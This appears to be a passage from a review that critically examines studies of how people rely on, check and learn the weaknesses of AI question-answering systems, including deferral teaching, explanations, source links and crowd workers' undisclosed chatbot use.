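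The comparison with the untaught group is hard to interpret because that group could see the AI's answers, while the taught group could not. The overall tie could mean that lessons and AI answers were equally useful, or that neither helped much. Two more groups, one with both kinds of help and one with neither, would have settled this.

The visible answers also distort the scores for self-answered and deferred questions. If an untaught worker finds the right answer and sees that the AI agrees, they might press the button because it takes less effort than highlighting the answer. A question they solved themselves then counts as deferred. This raises the untaught group's score on deferred questions and lowers its score on self-answered ones without changing the total. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this as one reason untaught workers did better on deferred questions, but it could equally explain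 why they did worse on the ones they answered themselves. The overall scores are safer to compare, and they differed by only 0.6 points.

No group worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether workers gained anything from it. The LIME group, who couldn't see the AI's answer and had learned little about the AI, scored 56.9 on the questions they answered themselves. If workers would have scored about 57 on all 15 questions alone, greedy teaching and the AI together added about one point. This estimate is rough because workers may have kept the questions they found easier. On the same assumption, a worker who deferred perfectly would have scored about 77.

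The margins of error are probably also too small. They are about what one would get by treating all 750 answers in a group as independent, although each worker gave 15 of them. If answers by the same worker had a modest correlation of 0.1, the result for self-answered questions would still be significant, with its test statistic falling from 2.9 to about 2.3, but the result for deferred questions would no longer be significant, with its test statistic falling from 2.0 to about 1.5.

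### The half who learned the right lessons

The researchers read the lessons without looking at the test scores and judged that 25 of the 50 workers in the greedy-teaching group had correctly identified which topics the AI was good and bad at. These workers scored 62.8 on the test, compared with 53.5 for the other 25. The researchers say people perform better when they draw the right lessons.

However, the researchers didn't randomly assign workers to learn or not to learn. A careful reader is more likely both to spot the pattern in the examples and to answer multi-hop questions correctly, even if the lessons are useless.

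The scores support this explanation. Workers with the right lessons scored 73.9 on the questions they answered themselves, compared with 60.6 for the others. They also took less time, an average of 0.54 minutes per question instead of 0.68. Their deferrals were only a little better. They deferred on about 61% of the questions the AI got right and 47% of those it got wrong, compared with 63% and 55% for the other half. If they had been no better than the others at answering questions themselves, their better deferrals would have gained them only two or three of the nine extra points.

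These workers had correctly written down which topics the AI was bad at and could see their notes during the test, yet they still let it answer 47% of the questions on which it was certain to be wrong. They may have forgotten to look, struggled to match a question to a topic, or preferred to let the AI answer because it was quicker. A correct mental model wasn't enough to produce good decisions. The notes couldn't help with two of the 11 topics, which never came up in the nine examples, but those topics made up only a small part of the test.

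The evidence is stronger that greedy teaching helped more people identify the AI's good and bad topics. Workers were randomly assigned to groups, and 14 of the 50 in the LIME group identified the topics, compared with 25 in the greedy-teaching group. But it isn't clear which part of the teaching helped. Only the greedy-teaching group saw word lists, and a list containing "shrubs", "plants" and "flowering" makes the topic almost obvious. To show whether the greedy procedure mattered, the experiment would have needed a group that saw the word lists with randomly chosen examples.

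### Whether real models have topics to learn

Mozannar and colleagues first looked for weak spots in a real question-answering program, SAE-large, which scored 82.8 F1 when given only the relevant paragraphs. No topic was significantly harder for it. Its performance differed on questions beginning with "why" or "how", and it did worse on a cluster that included questions about what two people have in common. The researchers switched to a simulated AI because these weak spots were too few and too small to teach.

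This makes some of the "wrong" lessons look more sensible. Fourteen workers wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow, or about the kind of question instead of its topic. One suggested that the AI did better when the question and the passage shared exact phrases. That is quite a good guess about a real program, since word matching is a known shortcut on HotpotQA, and it counted as a mistake only because the researchers had tied the AI's errors to topics.

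A simulated AI with sharp boundaries therefore made it easier for the teaching to succeed. If half of the workers couldn't learn which topics an AI always got wrong, they would probably find it harder to learn about an AI that fails on, say, 30% of questions in one area and 20% in another.

A program could also decide for people when to let the AI answer. In a simulation with pictures, four teaching examples raised the accuracy of a simulated, perfectly taught person from 91.0% to 96.3%, while a program that decided who should answer reached 97.1%. Mozannar and colleagues give several reasons for still leaving the decision to people. The law may require it, the person may have information the program lacks, and the program needs retraining for each new user. These reasons are good ones in a hospital but weaker when a crowd worker and an AI are reading the same two paragraphs.

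### Giving people the rules

Designers need to know the AI's weak spots before they can teach them, so they could simply tell people what those weak spots are. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* because only half the workers in the earlier experiment had worked out the rules for themselves.

The IntegrAI method starts with records of how people perform alone and when they choose to use the AI. It searches for groups of similar cases in which people should use the AI either more often or less often. A language model then describes each group. To sharpen the description, the program finds cases that fit it but lie outside the group, and cases inside the group that don't fit, and has the model revise it. One group of road photographs was first described as "the highway during the night" in various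 weather. After two rounds, the description also included the feature that distinguished the group, an uncongested road.

Before starting work, people go through what product designers call "onboarding". They first see a card listing the AI's average accuracy, their own likely accuracy and the AI's accuracy on particular groups of cases. They then work through an example from each group, get feedback, and read the rule with more examples. Afterwards, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

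The researchers tested the method on two tasks. In the first, Prolific workers looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an AI. The AI was 78% accurate, compared with 72% for people alone. Onboarding raised the accuracy of workers using the AI by 5.2%. In the second, workers answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 69% of the time. Onboarding had no effect, and recommendations about when to use the AI, shown without onboarding, made workers less accurate.

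This is discouraging because the exam questions are closer to multi-hop questions. A lack of weak spots doesn't explain the result, since the researchers had deliberately included five subjects on which the model did much better than average and five on which it did much worse. One possible reason is that workers saw the model's answer with a one-sentence explanation, and a plausible argument about the question at hand may easily outweigh a general rule that the model is weak in that subject. Someone looking at a blurred photograph sees only a box around the supposed traffic light and a confidence score, so they have less to weigh against a rule about the AI's record.

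### Learning from experience

Most people never go through onboarding and have to learn an AI's weaknesses by using it. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes users who tested an AI on moves that seemed obvious, then used its responses to decide how much to leave to it later. A worker answering multi-hop questions could likewise test the AI on a few they had already solved. But this takes time, and workers who get a fixed reward have little reason to spend it.

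People do take account of how often an AI fails. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 adults an AI's attempts at drawing ten diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, which would earn them 50 cents for each success. Like deferring, this meant committing to the AI before seeing its output.

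The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Participants sensibly bid less after more failures, but their bids fell by only six cents. A 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents and a 50% chance is worth 25 cents, a difference of 20 cents. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, which may have made them doubt their chances whatever the AI's record. But even people who expected their own instructions to work only half as well should have lowered their bids by ten cents.

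Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, since an AI that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, which wasn't a significant difference. For deferring, it would be more useful to know whether people who had seen the AI fail on simple diagrams then bid less for simple ones in particular. The main tests compared only average bids, so they can't show whether people had learned where the AI fails or only how often.

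Explanations can help people learn how an AI behaves, but perhaps only if they are reliable. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants practised predicting an AI's decisions over 20 trials, with feedback after each. The group that saw only correct explanations was doing better than chance by the seventh trial. When 85% or fewer of the explanations were correct, average accuracy never rose clearly above chance. The study could have missed a small amount of learning, but a real model's explanations are unlikely to all be correct.

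### An adviser that is always wrong

An AI that is always wrong should be the easiest to learn to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using general reasoning questions that each had two possible answers and didn't require combining passages. One asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. Another asked whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size on day five or day nine.

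Participants first answered 30 such questions and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for a particular answer. For the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

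These participants saw the advice and the arguments for it, unlike the workers who had to defer blindly. The experiments therefore examine how an adviser's record affects people's willingness to follow the advice.

| Fifth question | Told the right answers? | Switched if the adviser had always been right | Switched if it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
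| Participant was unsure (second experiment) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant was sure and correct (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant was sure and correct (third experiment) | No | 38% | 48% |

Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation became much less willing to follow an adviser that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference to whether participants followed it. The first two experiments took place at different times, but the same pattern appeared in the third, which randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not.

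Feedback didn't always stop people who were unsure of their own answer from following a bad adviser. After the adviser had answered all four previous questions wrong, 61% still switched to its answer on the fifth, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Around 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. As with the workers who ignored their own notes, people's opinion of the AI was more accurate than their decisions about when to rely on it.

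People noticed some of the false arguments even without feedback. In the second experiment, they switched answers less often on the first four questions when the adviser was always wrong (53%) than when it was always right (83%). But they didn't become more suspicious of the adviser that was always wrong by the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

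In most of the groups, trust also seemed to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, people switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to a human's 50% of the time. By the fifth question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, perhaps because these advisers often couldn't explain even a right answer convincingly.

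The participants had no financial incentive to answer correctly, and five short conversations are very different from months of use. People who know a subject well can normally judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, but the study removed this clue. The adviser agreed with each participant on exactly two of the first four questions, and each participant had been right on exactly two. In ordinary life, people might therefore learn somewhat more without feedback than they did here.

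Still, a worker who hands over multi-hop questions and never finds out the answers has even less to learn from than the participants without feedback, who at least saw the adviser's arguments. Onboarding with questions whose answers are known gives workers feedback, but only about the AI's past performance. In the third experiment, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question, even if it had been right on the first four. Among people whose feedback had confirmed its good record, the adviser talked 67% out of a correct answer they had been sure of, compared with 38% of those who had no feedback. Workers who have learned to trust an AI on certain topics could be similarly misled if its developer replaces the model with one that has different weaknesses.

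## Judging an answer the AI has given

When people can see the AI's answer, a designer can help them judge it by showing the text it came from or the information they need to check it. These are often different. In the earlier question about a non-Swedish actress, the AI found Alicia Vikander's name in the paragraph about the film, but people need a sentence about her nationality to see that the answer is wrong.

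### Supplying the missing paragraph

Goyal and colleagues tested how much that second piece of information helps. They randomly assigned Prolific workers to four groups, with 95 workers in the final sample. Each worker saw ten HotpotQA questions with the AI's answers, seven of which were correct. The workers said whether they agreed with each answer and rated their confidence in that judgement from 1 to 5.

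Everyone saw the paragraph that contained the correct answer. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw the other paragraph needed to check the answer, and a third saw both paragraphs with the supporting facts highlighted. A fourth group also saw a second paragraph, which was useful about half the time and otherwise covered a related topic but didn't help.

One question asked which publication the journalist Prakhar Gupta wrote for had closed after the Indian statesman Rajaji died. The AI picked South Asian Voices, one of five publications listed in the paragraph on Gupta, but nothing in that paragraph shows which one closed. According to the second paragraph, the magazine *Swarajya* declined after Rajaji died in 1972 and closed in 1980.

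| What workers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 89% | 61% | 73% |
| Both paragraphs | 88% | 47% | 77% |
| Mixed group, when the extra paragraph was useful | 93% | 53% | 78% |
| Mixed group, when it was irrelevant | 74% | 60% | 65% |

Someone who accepted every answer would have judged 70% correctly, so even workers with both paragraphs did only slightly better than that.

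Goyal and colleagues ran many tests, so they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.01. The fall in acceptance of wrong answers, from 61% to 47%, has a reported p-value of 0.01, which may have been rounded from either side of that threshold. The paper also gives the standard error of the 61% as six percentage points in one place and four in another. About 24 workers per group judged three wrong answers each, and the resulting 70 or so judgements are consistent with a standard error of six points. With errors of that size in both groups, the p-value would be about 0.09. The small rise in overall accuracy (p = 0.14) wasn't significant by any usual threshold. The second paragraph plausibly helped people catch mistakes, but this experiment is weak evidence of how much.

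Workers with only one paragraph still accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones. Some probably knew the missing facts, and others could guess by elimination. One question asked which song from a self-titled album featured in a 1965 film starring Jon Voight. The paragraph about the band mentions only one song, "A Famous Myth", so a reader could accept the AI's correct answer without knowing anything about the film. The second paragraph might even have made the reader doubt that answer, because it dates the film, *Midnight Cowboy*, to 1969 and the novel it is based on to 1965.

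One participant noticed that a paragraph covered only one of the two games in a question, but still chose "certain" because the AI seemed right most of the time. That was a sensible reason to agree with the AI, but not to be certain. The 47% is more worrying than the 61%, because those workers could have caught the mistakes using the information on their screen.

The second paragraph also seemed to make workers more confident. Their average confidence rose from 4.05 to 4.49 when they judged correctly and from 3.55 to 3.89 when they judged wrongly. Goyal and colleagues call both increases significant in their introduction, but the p-values of 0.08 and 0.03 do not meet their own threshold. The 0.08 may be a misprint, since the paper's standard errors imply a much smaller p-value. If the second increase is real, people who overlook the evidence in front of them are more confident in their mistakes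 than people who never saw it.

Highlighting the supporting facts made little difference to how often workers accepted wrong answers (46% with highlights, 47% without), and they were just as confident in their mistakes. The highlights can't have saved much effort, because workers had only two short Wikipedia paragraphs to read. Highlights might help more in the ten-paragraph version of HotpotQA. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, also found that highlighting had no significant effect on over-reliance.

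The irrelevant paragraphs may have led workers to reject right answers. Workers accepted 74% of right answers when they saw an irrelevant paragraph, compared with 89% in the group that saw no extra paragraph. They may have taken the lack of support as a sign that the AI was wrong. Goyal and colleagues chose the useful paragraphs using HotpotQA's own records, but a real system would have to search for them and would sometimes fetch the wrong one.

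### Explanations without the evidence

Many programs built for HotpotQA give an answer together with the sentences they consider relevant. Researchers usually score those sentences by their overlap with the supporting facts that crowd workers marked. A high score doesn't guarantee that a reader can use the sentences to check the answer, as Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) showed in *F1 is Not Enough!*

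One question asks for the area of the desert surrounding the town of Ghanzi. A program correctly answers 900,000 km² and shows two sentences as its explanation. One places Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert, and the other is about the size of Ghanzi. The program took its answer from a sentence giving the desert's area, but it doesn't show that sentence. Schuff and colleagues call this a silent fact. The sentence about the town's size is an unused fact, because it has nothing to do with the answer. The program gets full marks for the answer and an F1 of 0.5 for the explanation, because only one of the two sentences it shows is relevant and it shows only one of the two it should. Yet a reader can't tell from these sentences whether 900,000 km² is correct.

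F1 can also give a helpful explanation a low score. If a program gives a wrong answer and shows the sentence that led to it, the reader may spot the mistake immediately. But that sentence scores zero if it isn't among the supporting facts for the correct answer.

Schuff and colleagues proposed two alternative scores. The answer-location score measures how often the answer appears in the sentences shown. If $A$ is the total number of answers, $I$ the number inside those sentences and $O$ the number outside them,

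$$\text{LocA} = \frac{I}{A+O}$$

The fact-removal score tests whether the program depends on the sentences it shows. The researchers delete up to four of them and record the share of answers that change, $c_{\text{rel}}$. They then do the same with sentences the program considered irrelevant, which gives $c_{\text{irr}}$. The score is

$$\text{FARM} = \frac{c_{\text{rel}}}{1 + c_{\text{irr}}}$$

An existing program changed 77.1% of its answers in the first test and 16.4% in the second, so its score is $0.771/1.164$, or about 0.66.

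The researchers built two programs to improve these scores. "Select and forget" first picks sentences, then finds an answer using only those. The other kept the existing program's design, but its training penalised mismatches between answers and explanations. Forty people then took part in an experiment with four conditions, one for each of the three programs and one for HotpotQA's own answers and supporting facts. Each person saw 25 questions with the answers and sentences from one condition, and judged whether each answer was right.

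| | Existing program | Select and forget | Mismatch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| Joint F1 (answer and sentences) | 52.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| Answer-location score | 60.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| Fact-removal score | 66.2 | 75.5 | 73.3 |
| People's correct judgements, against existing program | – | 9.2% more | 10.8% more |
| Wrong answers people took as right, against existing program | – | 9.3% fewer | 6.4% fewer |

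People were worst at judging the existing program's answers, although it had the highest answer F1 and the highest joint F1. That would make sense if the sentences it showed often left out the evidence. But each condition had only about ten people, and the paper gives no significance tests for these differences. The program trained with the penalty also showed more sentences than the existing one, so people may have done better with it simply because they had more to read.

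Schuff and colleagues then checked whether each automatic score ranked the programs in the same order as the human measures did. They conclude that their new scores predict behaviour better than F1. This comparison proves very little because it covers only three programs, which have six possible orders. HotpotQA's own answers had to be left out because no program had produced them. A score unrelated to a human measure would match its order one time in six and reverse it equally often. The researchers compared 19 scores with ten human measures, so chance alone would produce about 32 matches and as many reversals. Even with four conditions, an unrelated score would match one time in 24.

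A larger follow-up, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022), supports the criticism of F1 better than the original experiment does. The researchers took ten programs from HotpotQA's public ranking and added five artificial ones, such as one that gave correct answers with random sentences. Seventy-five Mechanical Turk workers, five per program, each rated 25 answers and explanations. The researchers compared the automatic scores with these ratings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of programs and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Most of the correlations were below 0.5.

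They also found that joint F1, the score used to rank programs, matched people's ratings less and less over time. Within 12-month windows, the correlation fell from moderately positive to negative. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Developers may well have raised their scores in ways that didn't help readers, but each correlation is based on only a few programs, because the ten programs were spread over several years.

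The follow-up relied mainly on workers' ratings of whether an explanation helped them decide if an answer was correct, but people can find a misleading explanation very helpful.

### Showing more than one answer

An AI can also show alternatives to its answer, so that people who reject that answer can choose another. In *Thought Flow Nets*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2021) compared a single answer with a list of the three most likely answers and with a "thought flow", a sequence in which the AI revises its answer.

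The program assigns a score to every possible start and end of the answer in the text. Call this set of scores $z$. A small second program estimates the F1 of the current answer, $s$, without knowing the correct one. The system then changes the scores in whatever direction would raise that estimate:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \alpha\,\nabla_{z}\, s$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. After one or more steps, a different answer may come out on top. Asked which South African politician won an indirect presidential election with 277 votes, the program first chose Kgalema Motlanthe and then switched to Jacob Zuma, who was correct.

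Fifty-five Mechanical Turk workers each answered 30 HotpotQA questions, ten with a single answer from the program on display, ten with a list of three answers, and ten with a thought flow. Each of the program's answers appeared with the sentence it came from. Workers gave their own answers, using only the information on the page. They scored highest with the thought flow, second highest with the list, and lowest with the single answer. All three pairwise differences were significant.

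But the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop the revisions. They ended each sequence at its best point, so the final answer could never score lower than the first. With this stopping rule, revision raised the program's score on HotpotQA by up to 9.6 F1 points. The gain was probably larger in the experiment, which used only questions where the program had changed its answer at least once. Without the correct answers to determine when to stop, only very small steps improved the program's answers consistently, and only slightly. Larger steps eventually made the answers worse.

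Workers who saw a thought flow saw better answers as well as a different presentation, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A fourth group that saw only the final revised answer would have shown whether seeing the sequence of answers helped. Workers also found the thought flow more humanlike and believed its answers more often, but this could also be because more of the answers were right.

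The result for the three-answer list is easier to trust because the program produced the list without knowing the correct answer. Workers took longer with three answers than with one, presumably because they had more sentences to compare. In Xu and colleagues' study, workers also did better on uncertain questions after seeing the AI's two most likely answers.

### Reasons written by a model

Current chatbots usually explain an answer in their own words instead of pointing to a sentence. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of help on StrategyQA's yes/no questions. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed qualification tests answered each question, read a language model's reason without seeing its answer, and then answered again. Five workers answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer.

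A reason counted as useful if the majority went from wrong to right after reading it, and as not useful if the majority was wrong after reading it. If the majority was right both before and after reading it, the reason counted as "unsure", because people may not have needed it.

| | GPT-3 | T5-3B | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 60% | 57% | 67% |
| Useful reasons | 20% | 18% | 15% |
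| Not useful | 26% | 35% | 44% |
| Unsure | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Workers right after reading (useful plus unsure) | 74% | 65% | 56% |

T5-Large was the most accurate of the three models but wrote the least useful reasons. The researchers had trained it on all of StrategyQA's training questions, so it may have learned to guess the answers without learning to explain them. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which model best informs people.

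Joshi and colleagues classed only 18% of the reasons from the three models as useful and 35% as not useful. These categories don't show whether the reasons helped overall, because "not useful" includes questions that people got wrong both times as well as questions on which they switched from the right answer to a wrong one after reading a reason. If the majority had started with the right answer in more than half of the "not useful" cases, the reasons would have hurt more often than they helped.

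The table allows a rough estimate of the effect of T5-Large's reasons. Workers were right both before and after reading GPT-3's reasons on 54% of the questions, so at least 54% of their first answers were correct. If their first answers were equally accurate before they read T5-Large's reasons, those reasons raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, from 54% to 56%, and may have lowered it.

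A false reason can also help people answer correctly. One question asks whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The model's reason dated the movement's start to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and Capone's birth to 1888, but it still led people to the right answer, yes. On another question, whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins, a reason describing Atkins as a good friend who had recorded with 50 Cent led people to the wrong answer.

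Current models make fewer mistakes like these, but even with a better model, the workers would have had no way to check either claim on the screen. A reason like this gives them another claim to believe or doubt, whereas Goyal and colleagues' second paragraph contained evidence from Wikipedia.

### What checking costs

Even when people can check an answer, they may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of doing the task or checking the AI against the benefit of getting it right, so over-reliance is not an unavoidable human bias. On this account, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

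In five studies, 731 Prolific workers solved mazes that each had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time, and some workers also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route would find the mistake.

In the first study, highlighting the route made no clear difference in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in 50 × 50 mazes, which take much longer to solve. The researchers had also predicted a benefit in the 25 × 25 mazes, so an explanation apparently has to save a lot of effort to reduce over-reliance. In further studies, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow, such as a highlighted route instead of a list of directions like "left, up, right". Over-reliance also fell when correct answers earned more money.

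The argument can be put in numbers for multi-hop questions. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $r$ the chance that checking a wrong answer leads to the right one, $b$ the reward for a correct answer and $k$ the cost of the time spent checking. If checking never makes a right answer wrong, it pays only when

$$(1-a)\,r\,b > k$$

Su and colleagues' workers took 97 seconds, or about 32 cents' worth of time, to answer a question from its paragraphs. If the AI is right 70% of the time and checking its answer this way always leads to the right one, checking pays only when a correct answer earns more than about $1.08. If an aid cut the checking time to 20 seconds, that threshold would fall to about 22 cents.

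Goyal and colleagues paid everyone a flat $2.25, so their workers had no financial reason to look for mistakes. The median worker finished in about nine minutes, or less than a minute per question.

This account explains several of the earlier results. The second paragraph made it possible to check the answer, whereas highlighting two short paragraphs saved almost no time. Joshi and colleagues' workers could read a reason quickly, but would have had to look up its claims elsewhere to check them.

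Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations, though. A route that goes through a wall is definitely wrong, and people can check for this without outside knowledge. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that every explanation exposed the AI's mistakes. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may have no visible flaw, in which case making it easier to read only makes people more likely to believe it.

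### Sources and reasoning steps

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that evidence is a safer aid than an explanation, but their results differ more on whether people can find mistakes in a model's reasoning.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations and source links. They gave 308 Prolific workers eight yes/no or two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Workers saw answers from a supposed AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Depending on the question, the answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Some of the questions require combining two facts, such as the populations of Brazil and South America, though the set wasn't designed to be multi-hop.

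The first two rows of the table are the experiment's results. The last two are workers' overall accuracy, calculated from those results, when the AI is right half the time, as in the experiment, and when it is right 90% of the time.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
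| Workers' accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Workers' accuracy, AI right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Workers opened a link only about a quarter of the time, but that could be enough to explain the drop in acceptance of wrong answers. Without an explanation, links reduced that acceptance by ten percentage points, which would require about one in three of the workers who clicked to change their minds. The links were real and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong, so opening one could expose the mistake.

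Links alone worked best in the experiment because Theta was wrong so often. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, explanations alone would lead to higher accuracy than links alone with an AI that is right more than about 75% of the time, and providing both would be best with one that is right 90% of the time. A designer who mainly wants to prevent people from accepting wrong answers would still choose links.

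Workers who saw only Theta's answers accepted more wrong ones than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. So some of the apparent over-reliance on Theta came from workers keeping their own mistaken beliefs.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave the country's population as about 213 million out of South America's 430 million. People relied less on these three answers than on the other wrong ones. This fits the idea that an explanation helps when it lets people check the answer, but the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so other features of those questions could be responsible.

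*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result for fact-checking, using cases in which the AI had low confidence in its judgement. When people saw search results and the AI's selected evidence but not its verdict, they judged 79.3% of cases correctly where the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without the AI's help. Where the AI was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly with this help and 61.5% without it, not a significant difference. Other forms of help raised accuracy more when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, so they didn't improve accuracy overall. A HotpotQA experiment could test the same idea by showing the supporting facts without the AI's answer.

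The studies of reasoning steps are harder to reconcile. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and planted one mistake in some of the explanations. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and saw a mistake in 7.7% of the correct explanations. When the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out, they identified the faulty step 57.1% of the time and saw a mistake in 19.2% of the correct explanations. Yet 26% chose the planned version as their favourite, compared with 22% for the plain one.

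These results suggest that people can find mistakes in a model's reasoning when asked to look, and that their preferences are a poor guide to which format works best. However, the results are weak evidence about multi-hop questions. For HotpotQA, the researchers planted mistakes in only two of the six formats, and did not plant any in the plain or planned format. Each person also looked for mistakes in only one problem, shown in all six formats, so someone who had just read a correct version could spot a mistake in the next by comparing the two. Each format received at most 50 judgements, so a handful of people could account for the difference in false alarms.

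Other studies found people less alert to mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who agreed with a model's conclusion were less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning, and they often missed omissions. Agreement may have made them less careful, or they may have agreed because they had missed the flaw. The fact-checking experiment by He, Hemmer and colleagues is better evidence that reasoning steps can persuade people, because it assigned participants to groups at random.

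The same problem arises when an AI carries out a task instead of answering a question. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed the work of an AI that operated a computer. Six participants accepted a wrong result because the steps leading to it looked reasonable. Another participant caught a mistake by noticing that the AI had not read a particular review to see whether its writer had a child. To notice this, the participant had to know what the task required, which the AI's list of steps didn't show.

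## Whether crowd workers' answers are their own work

An unaided condition shows how people perform alone only if the workers follow the instruction not to use AI. They are usually at home with a browser open and can paste a HotpotQA question and its ten paragraphs into a chatbot in seconds. If many do this, the experiment compares workers using the researchers' model with workers using other chatbots.

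People looked up answers to survey questions before they had chatbots to ask. Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Who's cheating on your survey?*, used the browsing records of a German panel from 2017 to see who searched for answers to questions about politics. Over four surveys, 23% of respondents did so at least once. On average, they looked up 8% of the items that asked them to type a politician's name, but only 1% of those that asked whether a listed event had happened. Most multi-hop questions also ask for a typed name or phrase.

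A chatbot can do more of the work than a search engine. For *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), Veselovsky and colleagues had 161 Prolific workers summarise scientific abstracts in 2023. Using a program trained to recognise machine-written summaries, they estimated that about a third of the workers' summaries came from a language model. That share is probably near the high end for Prolific at that time, because summarising is tedious for people and easy for a model.

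### Five surveys about drones

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured the problem in a more ordinary task. In July and August 2025, 250 workers in the United States answered questions about drones and privacy, some by choosing an option and some by writing a response. All had approval ratings above 98%, and the pay was $15 an hour.

The survey page recorded copying, pasting and typing. Xu and Malkin suspected workers of using AI if they had copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, if they had pasted text at least once per open-ended question, or if they admitted it when asked at the end. One worker pasted in the words "Ask ChatGPT", a label from the chatbot's page, and deleted them before submitting.

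| Survey | Platform | Workers | Suspected of using a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, workers asked not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, copying and pasting blocked | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The difference between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. But 40.8% of the workers in the first Mechanical Turk survey had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been one person with several accounts or a group working together. Mechanical Turk has since closed, but the result is a reason to distrust unaided scores collected there in its last few years. Some experiments, such as the one in which Mozannar and colleagues taught workers when to defer, predate ChatGPT.

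The differences within Prolific are too small to interpret. Workers in the third survey had to say whether they agreed to finish it without AI, and Xu and Malkin suspected none of them. But the first survey had only four suspects, and chance alone would give a split at least as uneven as four to none about 12% of the time. Even if the question had deterred everyone from using AI, the result could not have been significant.

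Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seems to have replaced one problem with another. Among the workers who couldn't paste, 29.4% of responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 13.7% lacked typing records, perhaps because the workers had disabled the tracking. Xu and Malkin could no longer look for pasting, so they estimated the 27.5% by inspecting each response, which means it isn't directly comparable with the 83.7%.

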